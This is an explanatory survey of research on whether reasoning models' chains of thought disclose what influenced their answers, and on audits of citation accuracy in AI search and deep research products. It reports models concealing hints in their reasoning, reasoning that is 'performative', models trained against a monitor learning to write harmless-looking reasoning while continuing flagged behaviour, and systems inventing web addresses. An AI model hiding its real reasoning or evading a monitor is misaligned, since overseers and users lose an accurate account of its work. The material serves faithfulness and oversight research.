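When the HR assistant rounded 13.5 days of leave up to 14, its chain of thought included the line "fractions round up". The line gives no source for the rule, so readers can't tell from it whether the old FAQ page caused the rounding. The answer also may not depend on the line. An experimenter could delete it, or change it to "fractions round down", and find that the assistant still answers 14.

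A chain of thought can disclose every influence on an answer even if the model would have given the same answer without any reasoning. An answer can also depend on steps in a chain of thought that omits why the model took them. Researchers test disclosure by changing the prompt and checking whether the chain of thought mentions the change, and they test dependence by changing the chain of thought and checking whether the answer changes. Most of these experiments use the raw chain of thought, which users of hosted models rarely see.

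### Adding a hint to the question

Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, biased models towards certain answers without telling them to choose those answers. In one version, the correct option in the prompt's worked multiple-choice examples was always in the same position, such as B. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025), GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose the option in that position. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%, but the chains of thought never mentioned the pattern and gave other reasons for the chosen option. The forum post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* points out that the experiment compared similar cases that differed in one biasing feature. The researchers could therefore attribute the change in the answers to that feature, even though no chain of thought mentioned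 it.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) used a more direct experiment, which *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated on newer models. The experimenter asks the model a multiple-choice question with and without a hint. The hint may be that a Stanford professor favours option C, that the model chose C in an earlier conversation, or that a leaked answer key gives C. If the hint changes the answer to C, the experimenter counts the answer as influenced, and a judge checks whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

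```
disclosure rate = influenced answers whose reasoning mentions the hint
                  / all influenced answers
```

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, first without a hint and then with one. With the hint, it keeps its original answer on 65, switches to another unhinted option on 5, and switches to the hinted option on 30. The chain of thought mentions the hint in 12 of those 30 cases, so the disclosure rate is 12/30, or 40%. The other 70 answers do not count, even if their reasoning mentions the hint, because nothing shows that the hint changed them.

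The count of influenced answers can be too high because models also change their answers by chance. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, checked this in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) for an earlier Anthropic test whose hints pointed to the correct option. It put 198 hard science questions to Claude Sonnet 3.7 twice without any hint. The model got 52 questions wrong the first time and answered 16 of those correctly the second time. In the invented example, if 6 of the 30 answers would have changed anyway and their reasoning does not mention the hint, the true rate is 12/24, or 50%. Anthropic's later work corrects for random guessing among all the options, but a model that has ruled out one or two has better odds of picking the hinted option by chance than this correction assumes.

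### Published disclosure rates

Young reports that Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. The chains of thought that omitted the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so length does not indicate a full account. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers raised the rates only modestly before they levelled off. When training led a model to exploit hints more often, its reasoning still mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

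Young tested 12 reasoning models from nine developers, including several released in late 2025 and early 2026, on 498 questions. Hints changed 10,276 answers. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the LLM judge, the overall disclosure rate was 69.7%. A second method, which looked for keywords and sent unclear cases to a panel of three LLM judges, gave 82.6%. These are the rates for half of the models:

| Model | Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | Keywords, then panel |
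|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 94.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 94.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 98.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 56.3% | 66.5% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 37.1% |

The keyword match requires only that the chain of thought mention the hint, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 had to judge whether the reasoning depended on it. A chain of thought that notes the professor's opinion and then argues independently for the same option passes the keyword match but should fail the stricter check. For the professor hint, the keyword match gave 97.3% and Claude Sonnet 4's judgments gave 53.9%. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 models by one method and seventh by the other.

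Studies have published at least three rates for DeepSeek-R1: 39% (Chen and colleagues), 59% (Chua and Evans, cited by Barez and colleagues) and 74.8% (Young). Young attributes the difference from Chen and colleagues' figure to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of a mention. METR also found that small changes in how the prompt presents a hint affect the rate. Each percentage therefore applies to a model under one set of hints and one judge, and the 39% does not measure the share of R1's ordinary reasoning that is faithful.

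How often a model's reasoning mentions a hint depends heavily on the kind of hint. In Young's tests, the rate was 79.4% for hints that claimed unauthorized access to the answer key but only 35.5% for hints that claimed the model had given the same answer before. Young also cites work by Cornish and Rogers on 445 logic puzzles, in which R1's reasoning mentioned 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. An outdated FAQ or a user's stated opinion is more like the hints that models tend to leave out.

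Users who see only the answer learn even less. By keyword count, about 87.5% of Young's chains of thought mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young suggests that models suppress the information, but they were prompted to select exactly one answer, so the answers may have been too short to mention the hint.

The 12 models include none of the large closed models that most people use. The published rates for closed models are from 2025, and outsiders cannot easily update them when a provider returns only a summary of the reasoning.

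### Truncating, corrupting and rewording the reasoning

To test whether a model's answer depends on its displayed reasoning, experimenters edit the chain of thought and keep the question the same. Lanham, Chen and colleagues did this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), using a 175-billion-parameter model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The model's chains of thought averaged four sentences, which is short by current standards.

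In the truncation test, researchers cut the chain of thought after each sentence and made the model answer from what was left. If the model gives the same answer with zero, one and two sentences of a four-sentence chain as it does with all four, it probably had in effect settled on its answer before it wrote the reasoning.

In the corruption test, the experimenters put a mistake into one sentence of the reasoning and let the model continue from there. In one question, 30% of a fictional people own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model originally multiplied 0.24 by 0.3 and reached the correct answer, 7.2%. When the experimenters changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. Its answer clearly depended on the written steps.

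For each test, Lanham and colleagues plotted how often the edited chain of thought led to the original answer against the position of the edit. They used the area above the curve to measure how much the answer depended on the chain of thought, with 0 meaning that the edits never changed the answer.

| Questions | Truncation score | Corruption score | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
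|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exam subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

On ARC Easy, the model was right 96% of the time without reasoning, so reasoning could improve its accuracy only slightly. On AQuA, the chain of thought changed the answer in more than 60% of cases. LogiQA was unusual because the answers depended on the reasoning but were hardly more accurate with it. How much the answers depended on the reasoning also varied with the size of the model.

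Lanham and colleagues also checked whether the text helps for some reason other than its content. Each extra token gives a model more computation before it answers, and it might use this for work that the text does not show. But when they replaced the reasoning with rows of dots, accuracy did not improve. To test whether the wording might contain information that people cannot read, they had another model reword the reasoning without seeing the question, and accuracy stayed almost the same. The result with the dots may not hold for every model, since Barez and colleagues cite later work in which models trained to use meaningless filler tokens did benefit from them.

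A low dependence score does not prove that the model ignored a step. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a model calculating the square root of 144 can still answer 12 after the step "144 = 12 × 12" is deleted, because it may have memorized the result and be able to reach it in several ways. Tests that remove passages had the same problem with the handbook and the FAQ. Edited reasoning may also be unlike anything in the model's training data, so a changed answer could be a reaction to unfamiliar text.

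A high score does not guarantee faithfulness either. If a professor's hint leads a model to construct a false derivation of option C, the answer may depend on that derivation. The chain of thought would then pass the corruption test without mentioning the hint. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* therefore treats Lanham and colleagues' metric as measuring how much the answer depends on the reasoning, and as a proxy for faithfulness. Parcalabescu and Frank are more sceptical. According to *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024), they remark that existing tests can be seen as measuring the consistency of a model's outputs rather than its inner workings.

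### Stopping a reasoning model partway

Current reasoning models write thousands of tokens, while Lanham and colleagues' model wrote four sentences. In *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026) applied the truncation test to five open-weight models. They cut each chain of thought at every tenth of its length, added text that ends the reasoning, and recorded the probability of each answer option.

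Accuracy rose as the models received more of their own reasoning. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, it went from between 31% and 42% with no reasoning to between 49% and 73% with all of it. The improvement could have come from the length or style of the text, so Ballon and colleagues also inserted three kinds of substitute text of the same length. The changes in accuracy across both of their question sets, relative to no reasoning, were as follows:

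| Inserted text | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The model's own reasoning | +18.1 to +33.1 |
| The same tokens in random order | +0.3 to +10.8 |
| Random tokens | -3.9 to +4.2 |
| Reasoning about another question | -18.4 to +3.0 |

Most of the benefit therefore came from what the text said about the question. This is stronger evidence that the answer depends on the reasoning than Lanham and colleagues had, because it rules out the generic effects of a long, orderly text. But on GPQA Diamond, 7% to 11% of questions went from a correct answer without reasoning to a wrong one with it.

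Interrupting a model can also distort its answers. The reasoning of Qwen3-8B, one of the five, often included a LaTeX command for boxing the final answer. The command biased the forced answer towards option A, and accuracy fell when the model received the last tenth of its own text, a problem that the final answers alone would not have revealed.

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared the answer a model could already give partway through its reasoning with the answer its text had revealed so far. The experiments used DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. The researchers made the model answer at successive points in its reasoning. They also used a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the final answer from the model's internal values. A separate LLM read the text up to the same point and either named the answer the reasoning had reached or reported that there was none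 yet.

On MMLU questions, which mostly require recall, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start, long before the LLM reading the text could identify the answer. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning "performative" because it reads like deliberation when the answer is already available inside the model. They calculated the difference between the rates at which the probe's and the reader's accuracy changed as more text arrived, where 0 means that both rose at the same rate. For R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA Diamond, so on the harder questions its answer developed at about the same rate as its text. The two benchmarks differed less for GPT-OSS, at 0.435 and 0.227.

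The word "performative" may be too harsh for some of this text, since a person who is fairly sure of an answer may still genuinely check it. In support of this, Boppana and colleagues found that passages where a model backtracked or reconsidered occurred almost exclusively in responses where the probe also registered large shifts, though they could not consistently show that the two happened at the same moment. Still, a page of reasoning about an easy question does not show that the model needed it. On MMLU, stopping once the probe was confident saved up to 80% of the tokens, with similar accuracy.

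### Does a chain of thought explain the answer?

Barez and colleagues argue that people should not treat a chain of thought as an explanation unless they have verified it some other way. They count a chain of thought as faithful only if its reasoning is correct, the answer depends on its steps, and it discloses all the relevant causes. They estimate that about a quarter of 1,000 recent papers that use chain of thought also present it as a way to interpret models.

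Besides the hint tests, there are cases of silent correction. In one, a model writes that the hypotenuse of a triangle is 16, then adds 13, the correct length, to the other two sides without mentioning the change. Following the written steps would give a different perimeter, so the model must have done some of the work elsewhere. Another study examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model combined a lookup of approximate sums with other calculations, but when asked how it got the answer, it described carrying digits, as children learn to do. The addition case is weaker evidence about chain of thought because the model gave its description after the answer, in reply to a separate question.

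Barez and colleagues suspect that the cause is the architecture. A language model processes information in many components in parallel, whereas text presents one step after another. A single line of reasoning can therefore capture at most one of several routes that contributed to the answer. They acknowledge that the evidence is still emerging and comes mostly from smaller models.

Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that any short text has to leave out most of a distributed computation, and that the hint test wrongly counts this incompleteness as unfaithfulness. They applied other measures of faithfulness to chains of thought that had failed the hint test. In some models, more than half of these passed at least one other measure. Allowing models to generate more text also made them much more likely to mention the hint.

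This is a good objection to calling such a chain of thought false. It is weaker when someone wants to know why an answer changed. If the hint moved the answer from B to C, an account that omits the hint leaves out the most important fact, even if its other steps are accurate.

### Steps that the model has to write down

Some reasoning steps are harder to leave out of the text than others. A model can do only a limited amount of computation for each token it generates. If a task needs more, the model has to write down an intermediate result and then use it as input. Using a professor's opinion that the answer is C requires no intermediate result, so the opinion can influence the answer without appearing in the text. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites a finding by Emmons and colleagues (2025) that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. It also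 cites a proposal by Levy and colleagues to regard the chain of thought as an "externalized computational state", a kind of working memory, rather than a message to a reader.

METR tested the idea on Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B, using mathematics problems that each model had failed in ten out of ten attempts. The answers were whole numbers, which made lucky guesses unlikely. The prompt also contained a clue. Some clues stated the answer, while others required work, such as counting the characters in a Latin sentence and adding 4,002. METR measured the difficulty of each clue by asking the model to solve it without reasoning.

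METR used two standards of faithfulness. The strict standard requires the chain of thought to mention that the model used a clue, while the relaxed standard requires only that it show every major step in working the clue out. Models often failed the strict standard, even on complex clues. But METR found only three plausible failures of the relaxed standard among 21,272 runs with clues that the models could not solve without reasoning.

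The relaxed standard can accept a partly false account. In one of METR's invented examples, the clue is "7 + 8 * 2". The model writes that it saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, later adds 7, and answers 23. This passes because the arithmetic is visible, although the story about the dream is false. Engineers looking for the calculation would find it, but the account would mislead users who want to know where the numbers came from.

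METR also tested whether a reader could tell when a model had used a clue, even if the text did not mention it. An LLM judge saw the problem, the reasoning and the answer, but not the clue. It identified 99.3% of the runs that used a clue, including about 99% of those with the easiest clues, and correctly classified 96.2% of the runs that did not use one. A chain of thought that jumps from failed attempts at a hard problem to the right number looks suspicious, whatever explanation it gives.

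These results come from favourable conditions. METR used an unusual prompt that pushed models to use the clues, because Claude Sonnet 3.7 otherwise ignored many of them. The runs with clues used problems that the models could not solve, while the runs without clues used problems that they sometimes could, so the judge may have been detecting the difference in difficulty. The judge would also raise many false alarms if clue use were rare. If 10 of 10,000 runs used a clue, a judge with these error rates would flag about 390 runs, about 380 of them wrongly.

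METR and Barez and colleagues disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. METR accepts that simple influences may leave no sign in the text, such as an applicant's protected characteristics affecting the review of a CV, or a model agreeing with its user. Somebody with a complaint would most want to know about these influences. In the HR example, a model without a calculator would probably have to write out part of the multiplication, but it could easily round up without writing anything, and the rounding is the step that the employee might dispute.

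Training can weaken the link between reasoning and answer even for complex tasks. Barez and colleagues cite experiments by Baker and colleagues, who penalized models for reasoning that a monitor had flagged. The models learned to write harmless-looking text while continuing the flagged behaviour. METR warns that future models may be able to do more without writing down their reasoning.

### What changes in a summary

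A summary of the reasoning is written by a separate process. According to *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026), that process typically uses a cheaper and less capable model. The model may drop a step or add one, even if the original reasoning was faithful.

Suppose hints change 100 answers, the raw reasoning mentions the hint in 60 of them, and the summaries keep half of those mentions. A reader sees the hint in 30 summaries. In the other 70 cases, the raw reasoning never mentioned the hint in 40 and the summary omitted it in 30, but the reader cannot tell which cases are which.

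Developers also cannot run the dependence tests on a summary, because the model generates its answer from the full reasoning and editing the summary would not affect it. If a provider returns the full reasoning only in encrypted form, developers cannot edit that either.

There is very little evidence on how well summaries preserve the original reasoning. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* compares summaries with the full reasoning for Claude models on competition mathematics and reports that the full reasoning is about five times as long. One summary left out all the mathematics and kept only the closing remarks on how to format the answer. A search found no other comparisons. These results do not show how often summaries lose or alter a decisive step. Researchers could measure this by running the hint test on an open-weight model such as gpt-oss, having a second model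 summarize the reasoning, and counting how many mentions of the hint remain in the summaries.

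## Audits of citations in deployed search and research systems

Outsiders can audit a commercial search engine's answers by checking whether the cited pages support the claims. They can't test whether the citations are faithful, because they can't edit the passages that the search engine gives its model.

### How an audit scores an answer

The auditor splits an answer into separate claims, downloads the pages the answer lists, and checks whether each page supports each claim. An LLM judge usually does both the splitting and the checking. Suppose a deep research agent makes five claims about a bridge and lists three pages. An empty cell means that the page neither supports the claim nor is cited for it.

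| Claim | City archive | Newspaper | Engineer's website |
|---|---|---|---|
| It opened in 1932 | Cited, supports | Supports | |
| It is 400 metres long | Cited, supports | | |
| It cost £2 million | Supports | Cited | |
| It carries 30,000 vehicles a day | | | |
| The city will replace it by 2040 | | | |

```
citation accuracy     = citations whose page supports the claim / all citations
                      = 2/3 = 67%
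unsupported claims    = claims that no listed page supports / all claims
                      = 2/5 = 40%
citation thoroughness = citations whose page supports the claim
                        / all claim-page pairs with support
                      = 2/4 = 50%
```

Citation accuracy can change while the share of unsupported claims stays the same. If the agent drops its citation to the newspaper, accuracy rises to 100%, but two of the five claims still have no support. A company could therefore improve its citation accuracy by citing less. If the agent instead points all three citations to the engineer's website, accuracy falls to zero, but the unsupported share stays at 40% because the archive is still on the list of sources and supports three claims.

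The claim about cost counts as supported, even though its citation leads to a newspaper article that doesn't mention the cost. The unsupported share therefore understates how often a cited link doesn't support its claim.

### DeepTRACE

In *DeepTRACE*, Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used these definitions to audit nine search and research modes. They drew their measures from an earlier usability study, in which participants identified 16 common failures. Besides citation accuracy and thoroughness, three measures concern the sources: the share of sources that the answer never cites, the share of relevant claims that no source supports, and the share of sources needed to back every supported claim. In the bridge example, this last share is one third, because the archive alone would be enough. The three measures of the text are the share of statements relevant to the question and, for debate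 questions, whether the answer gives only one side and whether it does so with complete confidence.

The researchers put 303 questions to each system, 168 from a debate website and 135 from experts. One debate question was "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" They tested the ordinary search modes of GPT, You.com, Perplexity and Microsoft's Copilot, and the deep research modes of these four and Google's Gemini. GPT-5 served as the LLM judge. These are the results for August 2025, with GPT-5's search mode for comparison:

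| System | Citation accuracy | Citation thoroughness | Unsupported claims | One-sided answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, search | 31.4% | 17.9% | 58.9% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5, deep research | 79.1% | 87.5% | 12.5% | 54.7% |
| You.com, deep research | 72.3% | 83.5% | 74.6% | 63.1% |
| Copilot, Think Deeper | 62.1% | 13.2% | 90.2% | 94.8% |
| Perplexity, deep research | 58.0% | 9.1% | 97.5% | 63.1% |
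| Gemini, deep research | 50.3% | 27.1% | 53.6% | 80.1% |

The paper summarizes citation accuracy as 40% to 80%. The lower figure seems to come from Gemini's score, which is 40.3% in the paper's text but 50.3% in its table. GPT-5's search mode scored below 40%.

Deep research improved GPT-5 on every measure in the table. For You.com and Perplexity, however, 75% and 98% of claims were unsupported in their deep research modes, compared with between 23% and 47% in their search modes. Deep research modes were less often overconfident on debate questions, though most of their answers still gave only one side.

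Some of the figures are hard to reconcile. Perplexity's deep research answers averaged 30 statements, of which about seven were relevant to the question. If 97.5% of those seven had no support, there was roughly one supported relevant statement for every six answers. Yet each answer had about six citations, and the judge accepted 58% of them. For both figures to be right, nearly all the accepted citations would have to belong to statements the judge classed as irrelevant, which seems unlikely. GPT-5's deep research mode scored exactly 87.5% on three measures, which may be a coincidence or a copying error. Someone should repeat the measurements before anyone relies on the unsupported shares.

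### Invented addresses and dead ones

Venkit and colleagues could not load about 15% of the listed pages and excluded them from the calculations that needed the pages' text. Some pages were behind paywalls and some no longer existed. A page might also fail to load because the model made up its address. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, looked for a way to tell these cases apart.

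The researchers requested each cited address and noted which ones returned an error or failed to connect. They then looked up the failed addresses in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. If the archive had a copy from any date, they classed the link as stale, because the page had once existed. If it had no copy, they classed the address as hallucinated. They did not count pages that blocked automated visitors, because nearly all of them worked when checked in a real browser.

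Rao and colleagues applied this method to answers from ten systems, which other researchers had already collected for a benchmark. Six of the ten are shown here:

| System | Failed to load | Hallucinated | Stale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, deep research | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |
| GPT-4o, search | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1, search | 5.4% | 5.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | 5.9% | 4.8% | 1.1% |
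| OpenAI, deep research | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, search | 7.8% | 3.0% | 4.8% |

Rao and colleagues report that deep research agents invented 10.7% of the web addresses they cited, compared with 4.8% for search models. But they tested only two deep research agents, and Gemini's supplied almost three quarters of that group's addresses. OpenAI's agent had a lower rate than most of the search models. Rao and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's agent cites only pages it has visited, but they could not inspect the system to check.

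Gaps in the archive can inflate the paper's hallucination rates, because the method counts a real address as invented if the page disappeared before the archive copied it. A footnote acknowledges this, but the paper still calls the rates lower bounds, on the mistaken grounds that the gaps make invented addresses look stale. The method also can't distinguish a wholly invented address from a real one with a single wrong character, though neither is any use to the reader.

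In a second test, three search models answered questions from 32 academic and professional fields. The share of links that failed to load was 4.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% for GPT-5.1 and 9.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On healthcare questions, Claude's rate was 17.4%. Of GPT-5.1's links, 18% went to Reddit, which limits automated checks. Rao and colleagues counted those links as working after trying some by hand. Counting them all as dead would raise GPT-5.1's rate to 26.7%.

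They also tried to correct the problem by giving the models a tool called urlhealth, which runs the same check while the model prepares its answer. On 435 questions, the share of links that failed to load fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude. GPT-5 nano, a much smaller model, called the tool but kept proposing addresses that the tool had flagged, and 7.5% of its final links still failed.

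The true rates after correction are probably somewhat higher, because the tool could not classify 10% to 20% of the addresses. When the researchers opened a sample of these in a real browser, 11% were dead, which would add roughly one or two percentage points to each model's rate. The tool also checks only that a page exists, so a model could pass the check by replacing a broken link with a working page that contains nothing about the claim.

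### Why published figures disagree

The answers that Rao and colleagues checked come from Du, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DeepResearch Bench*, a set of 100 research tasks written by experts. Du and colleagues had an LLM judge extract every statement with its cited address, merge duplicates, and decide whether the page supported the statement. They calculated the percentage for each task and then averaged the tasks. *DRACO* (2026), a benchmark from the search company Perplexity, also has 100 tasks and publishes a score for citation quality. The three sets of figures for the same companies' deep research products are far apart:

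| Product | Du and colleagues, spring 2025 | Venkit and colleagues, August 2025 | *DRACO*, early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 78.0% | 79.1% | 45.8% |
| Gemini | 81.4% | 50.3% | 51.5% |
| Perplexity | 90.2% | 58.0% | 64.6% |

For the DRACO score, experts wrote a list of weighted criteria for each task, about five of which concern citations to primary sources. The score is the points an answer earns divided by the most it could earn. Suppose a report gives a chief executive's pay correctly and links to a newspaper that printed the figure. Du and colleagues would count the citation as accurate, but the report would earn no points on a DRACO criterion that requires the company's own filing. A score of 46% therefore doesn't mean that 54% of the citations lack support.

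Perplexity built this benchmark from its own users' requests, and its own product ranked first. However, its researchers sent a task back for revision whenever Perplexity's system scored above 90% on it, which would tend to lower that system's results.

Du et al. and Venkit et al. define citation accuracy in nearly the same way, so the difference in their results for Gemini and Perplexity needs another explanation. The products may have changed between spring and August. The two teams also used different questions and judges, and may have treated unavailable pages differently. According to Rao et al., DeepResearch Bench assumes that the cited pages can be retrieved. If its 81.4% accuracy figure for Gemini excludes the 13.3% of citations whose addresses never existed, only about 71% of all Gemini's citations led to a supporting page. According to *DRBench Pro* (2026), a later benchmark, comparisons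 have to allow for differences in settings, model versions and definitions.

Neither accuracy figure falls when a report leaves claims uncited, as long as the report cites something. With Du and colleagues' method, a report with a hundred claims and only one citation scores 100% if that citation is good. *DREAM* (2026) uses a measure of citation integrity that also depends on how often a report cites sources for its claims. Two open-source agents, one of them using the strong model Claude Opus 4.6, scored below 5 on this measure because they rarely cited sources for their claims.

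A yes-or-no verdict also hides distinctions that matter to readers. *CompareDR* (2026) has its judge choose among "supported", "partial", "contradicted", "insufficient material" and "not cited". The judge may combine several cited pages, so a sentence can count as supported if one page backs its first half and another backs its second. A page that fails to load does not count as a contradiction. Because a true claim can have a useless citation, the judge separately assesses whether the claim is true.

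### Errors by the judge

Du and colleagues compared their judge with people on 100 pairs of statements and pages. It matched 96% of the human verdicts of support and 92% of the verdicts of no support. At those rates, a system whose citations all supported its statements would score about 96%, and correcting for the judge's errors would raise OpenAI's 78% only slightly, to about 80%.

Venkit and colleagues also tested their judge on 100 pairs and report a correlation of 0.62 with the human labels. If supported and unsupported pairs were equally common and the judge made both kinds of error equally often, it was wrong on about 19% of them. At that error rate, a system with 95% accurate citations would score about 78%, so the judge's errors could explain part of the gap between the two audits. GPT-5 also judged its own answers in this audit, and its deep research mode had the best results.

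*DRACO* shows how much a score can depend on the judge. Perplexity's best configuration scored 70.5% overall with Gemini 3 Pro as the judge, 75.5% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 50.4% with GPT-5.2. The top four systems kept their order, but OpenAI's o3 agent and Claude Opus 4.5 changed places. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the two standard Claude models 10 and 12 points higher than Gemini did, while its scores for every other system were within 5 points of Gemini's. This could mean that Claude Sonnet 4.5 favours models from its own developer.

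Better checkers can reduce these errors. *DeepFact* (2026), which tests programs that verify claims in research reports, found that its checker was 27.5 percentage points more accurate than SAFE, an established method. It attributes most of the remaining disagreements on other datasets to differences between human annotators, so even a perfect checker would not match every set of human labels.

In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (October 2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists rather than an LLM judge assessed about 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. The journalists, from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers and serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, in 31%. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its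 answers, largely because of poor sourcing. The broadcasters have a stake in the result because the assistants use their journalism and compete for their audience.

The 31% figure is a share of answers, so it is not comparable with a citation accuracy of 69%. If an answer has ten citations and each has a 4% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is 34%. A product's citations can therefore be accurate on average while many users still get a wrong one.

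### Finding the stage where a citation goes wrong

An audit of finished answers cannot show which source the model used, so it misses post-rationalization. It also doesn't show where in the system a citation error began. A deep research agent may consist of several agents that pass notes to one another, and any of them can lose a citation or change a fact.

*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) used execution traces to locate citation errors in three open-source systems: Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit. In each system, searcher agents collect and condense web pages, researcher agents write notes with citations, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. The execution trace contains the pages as the system received them, so the experimenters didn't have to download them again. It also lists every address the system retrieved, which let them filter out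 invented addresses. *Cited but Not Verified*, a comparison of 14 models, also documents the problem of invented addresses.

The audits compare each agent's output with its own inputs. An LLM judge first looks for passages in the inputs that support a sentence in the output. If it can't find enough support, the sentence counts as a hallucination. The judge then checks again using only the passages that had a citation. If support is now missing, the agent relied on uncited material. Finally, the judge checks whether the sentence has citations of its own and whether they cover all the passages needed to support it.

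To find where an error in the final report originated, the method first checks the agent that wrote the report. If that agent made a mistake, the method attributes the error to it and stops. Otherwise, the method checks the agent that wrote the supporting passage, and continues backward this way until it finds a mistake or reaches an original page.

In AI-Q, the researcher made mistakes in 70.8% of its sampled sentences and the orchestrator in 30.9%. Yet the method attributed 84.7% of the errors in final reports to the orchestrator and only 14.8% to the researcher, partly because many of the researcher's notes never reach the report. Another reason is that the method searches backwards and stops at the first mistake it finds. If the researcher invents a figure and the orchestrator then drops the figure's citation, the method attributes the error only to the orchestrator.

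The systems also made different kinds of errors. About 70% of the errors that AI-Q's orchestrator introduced into final reports concerned citations, and the rest were hallucinations. MS-Agent's reports sometimes cited the numbers of internal notes, which readers could not open. In TrajectoryKit, 95% of the errors were hallucinations, often a precise statistic attached to a source that did not contain it. TrajectoryKit runs all its agents on a small open-weight model, which Hirsch and colleagues suspect is the cause, but they did not test the system with a stronger model.

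The agents that summarized or quoted a single page made the fewest mistakes. In AI-Q, only 3.8% of the extracts from single pages had a problem, compared with 62.0% of the summaries that combined several pages. Hirsch and colleagues therefore gave AI-Q's orchestrator the extracts instead of the researcher's notes. Separately, they added an instruction not to use uncited information. They measured citation recall (the share of claims needing citations that are supported by the ones given) and citation precision (how good the citations themselves are).

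| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall | Citation precision | Report quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% | 87.6% | 52.6 |
| Extracts in place of notes | 69.7% | 94.1% | 52.4 |
| Added instruction | 69.6% | 91.0% | 52.6 |

Each recall figure has a standard error of 3 to 4 points, so the gains of about 5 points could be due to chance, although all three versions answered the same 50 questions. The diagnosis is also uncertain, because the method's choice among six labels matched the human label for 76% of 50 hand-labelled sentences. The judge selects supporting passages by their content, so even with the full execution trace, the method can't show that an agent used the passage that supports its sentence.

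## Experiments on how people use citations

A citation that doesn't support its claim does little harm if the reader opens the cited page and notices. Citations help people if they lead to accepting more of a system's correct answers and fewer of its wrong ones. If people accept more of both, the citations have increased overreliance as well as trust. To distinguish these outcomes, an experiment has to show people both correct and wrong answers and record which ones they accept.

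### Watching people check answers

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) began with a think-aloud study in June 2024, in which 16 people each used ChatGPT to answer three questions, one of them in mathematics. Participants could send as many messages as they liked and open any sources ChatGPT gave, but could not search the web themselves.

ChatGPT's first response was correct in 34 of the 48 cases, and participants' final answers agreed with it in 33 of them. It was wrong in 13 cases, and participants still agreed with it in 9 of those. Participants then answered the same questions again using suggested follow-up prompts, such as a request for sources, but gave the same answer in 44 of 47 cases.

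Over both rounds, participants reached the correct answer in 11 cases where ChatGPT had given a wrong one, and in 7 of these they had checked sources. One question was how many grains of rice would be on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on every square. ChatGPT used the wrong board size, and one participant accepted its answer until checking a source revealed the mistake. But in 4 of the 30 cases where participants checked sources, they still submitted ChatGPT's wrong answer.

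Some participants noticed inconsistencies, such as a response in which Paris had hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo but both had hosted twice. They often asked follow-up questions as a result. Sixteen people are too few to estimate rates reliably, so Kim and colleagues used the study to choose what to test in a larger experiment.

### Correct and wrong answers, with and without sources

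In August 2024, 308 adults in the United States each answered eight questions with help from "Theta", a fictional AI system. Each question had two possible answers. For example, one question asked whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Theta was right four times and wrong four times, but participants did not know this. Half of its responses included an explanation (a paragraph of supporting detail), and half included three links. Each participant saw every combination of correctness, explanation and links once.

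Kim and colleagues measured how often participants submitted the same answer as Theta:

| Theta's response | Agreement when Theta was correct | Agreement when Theta was wrong |
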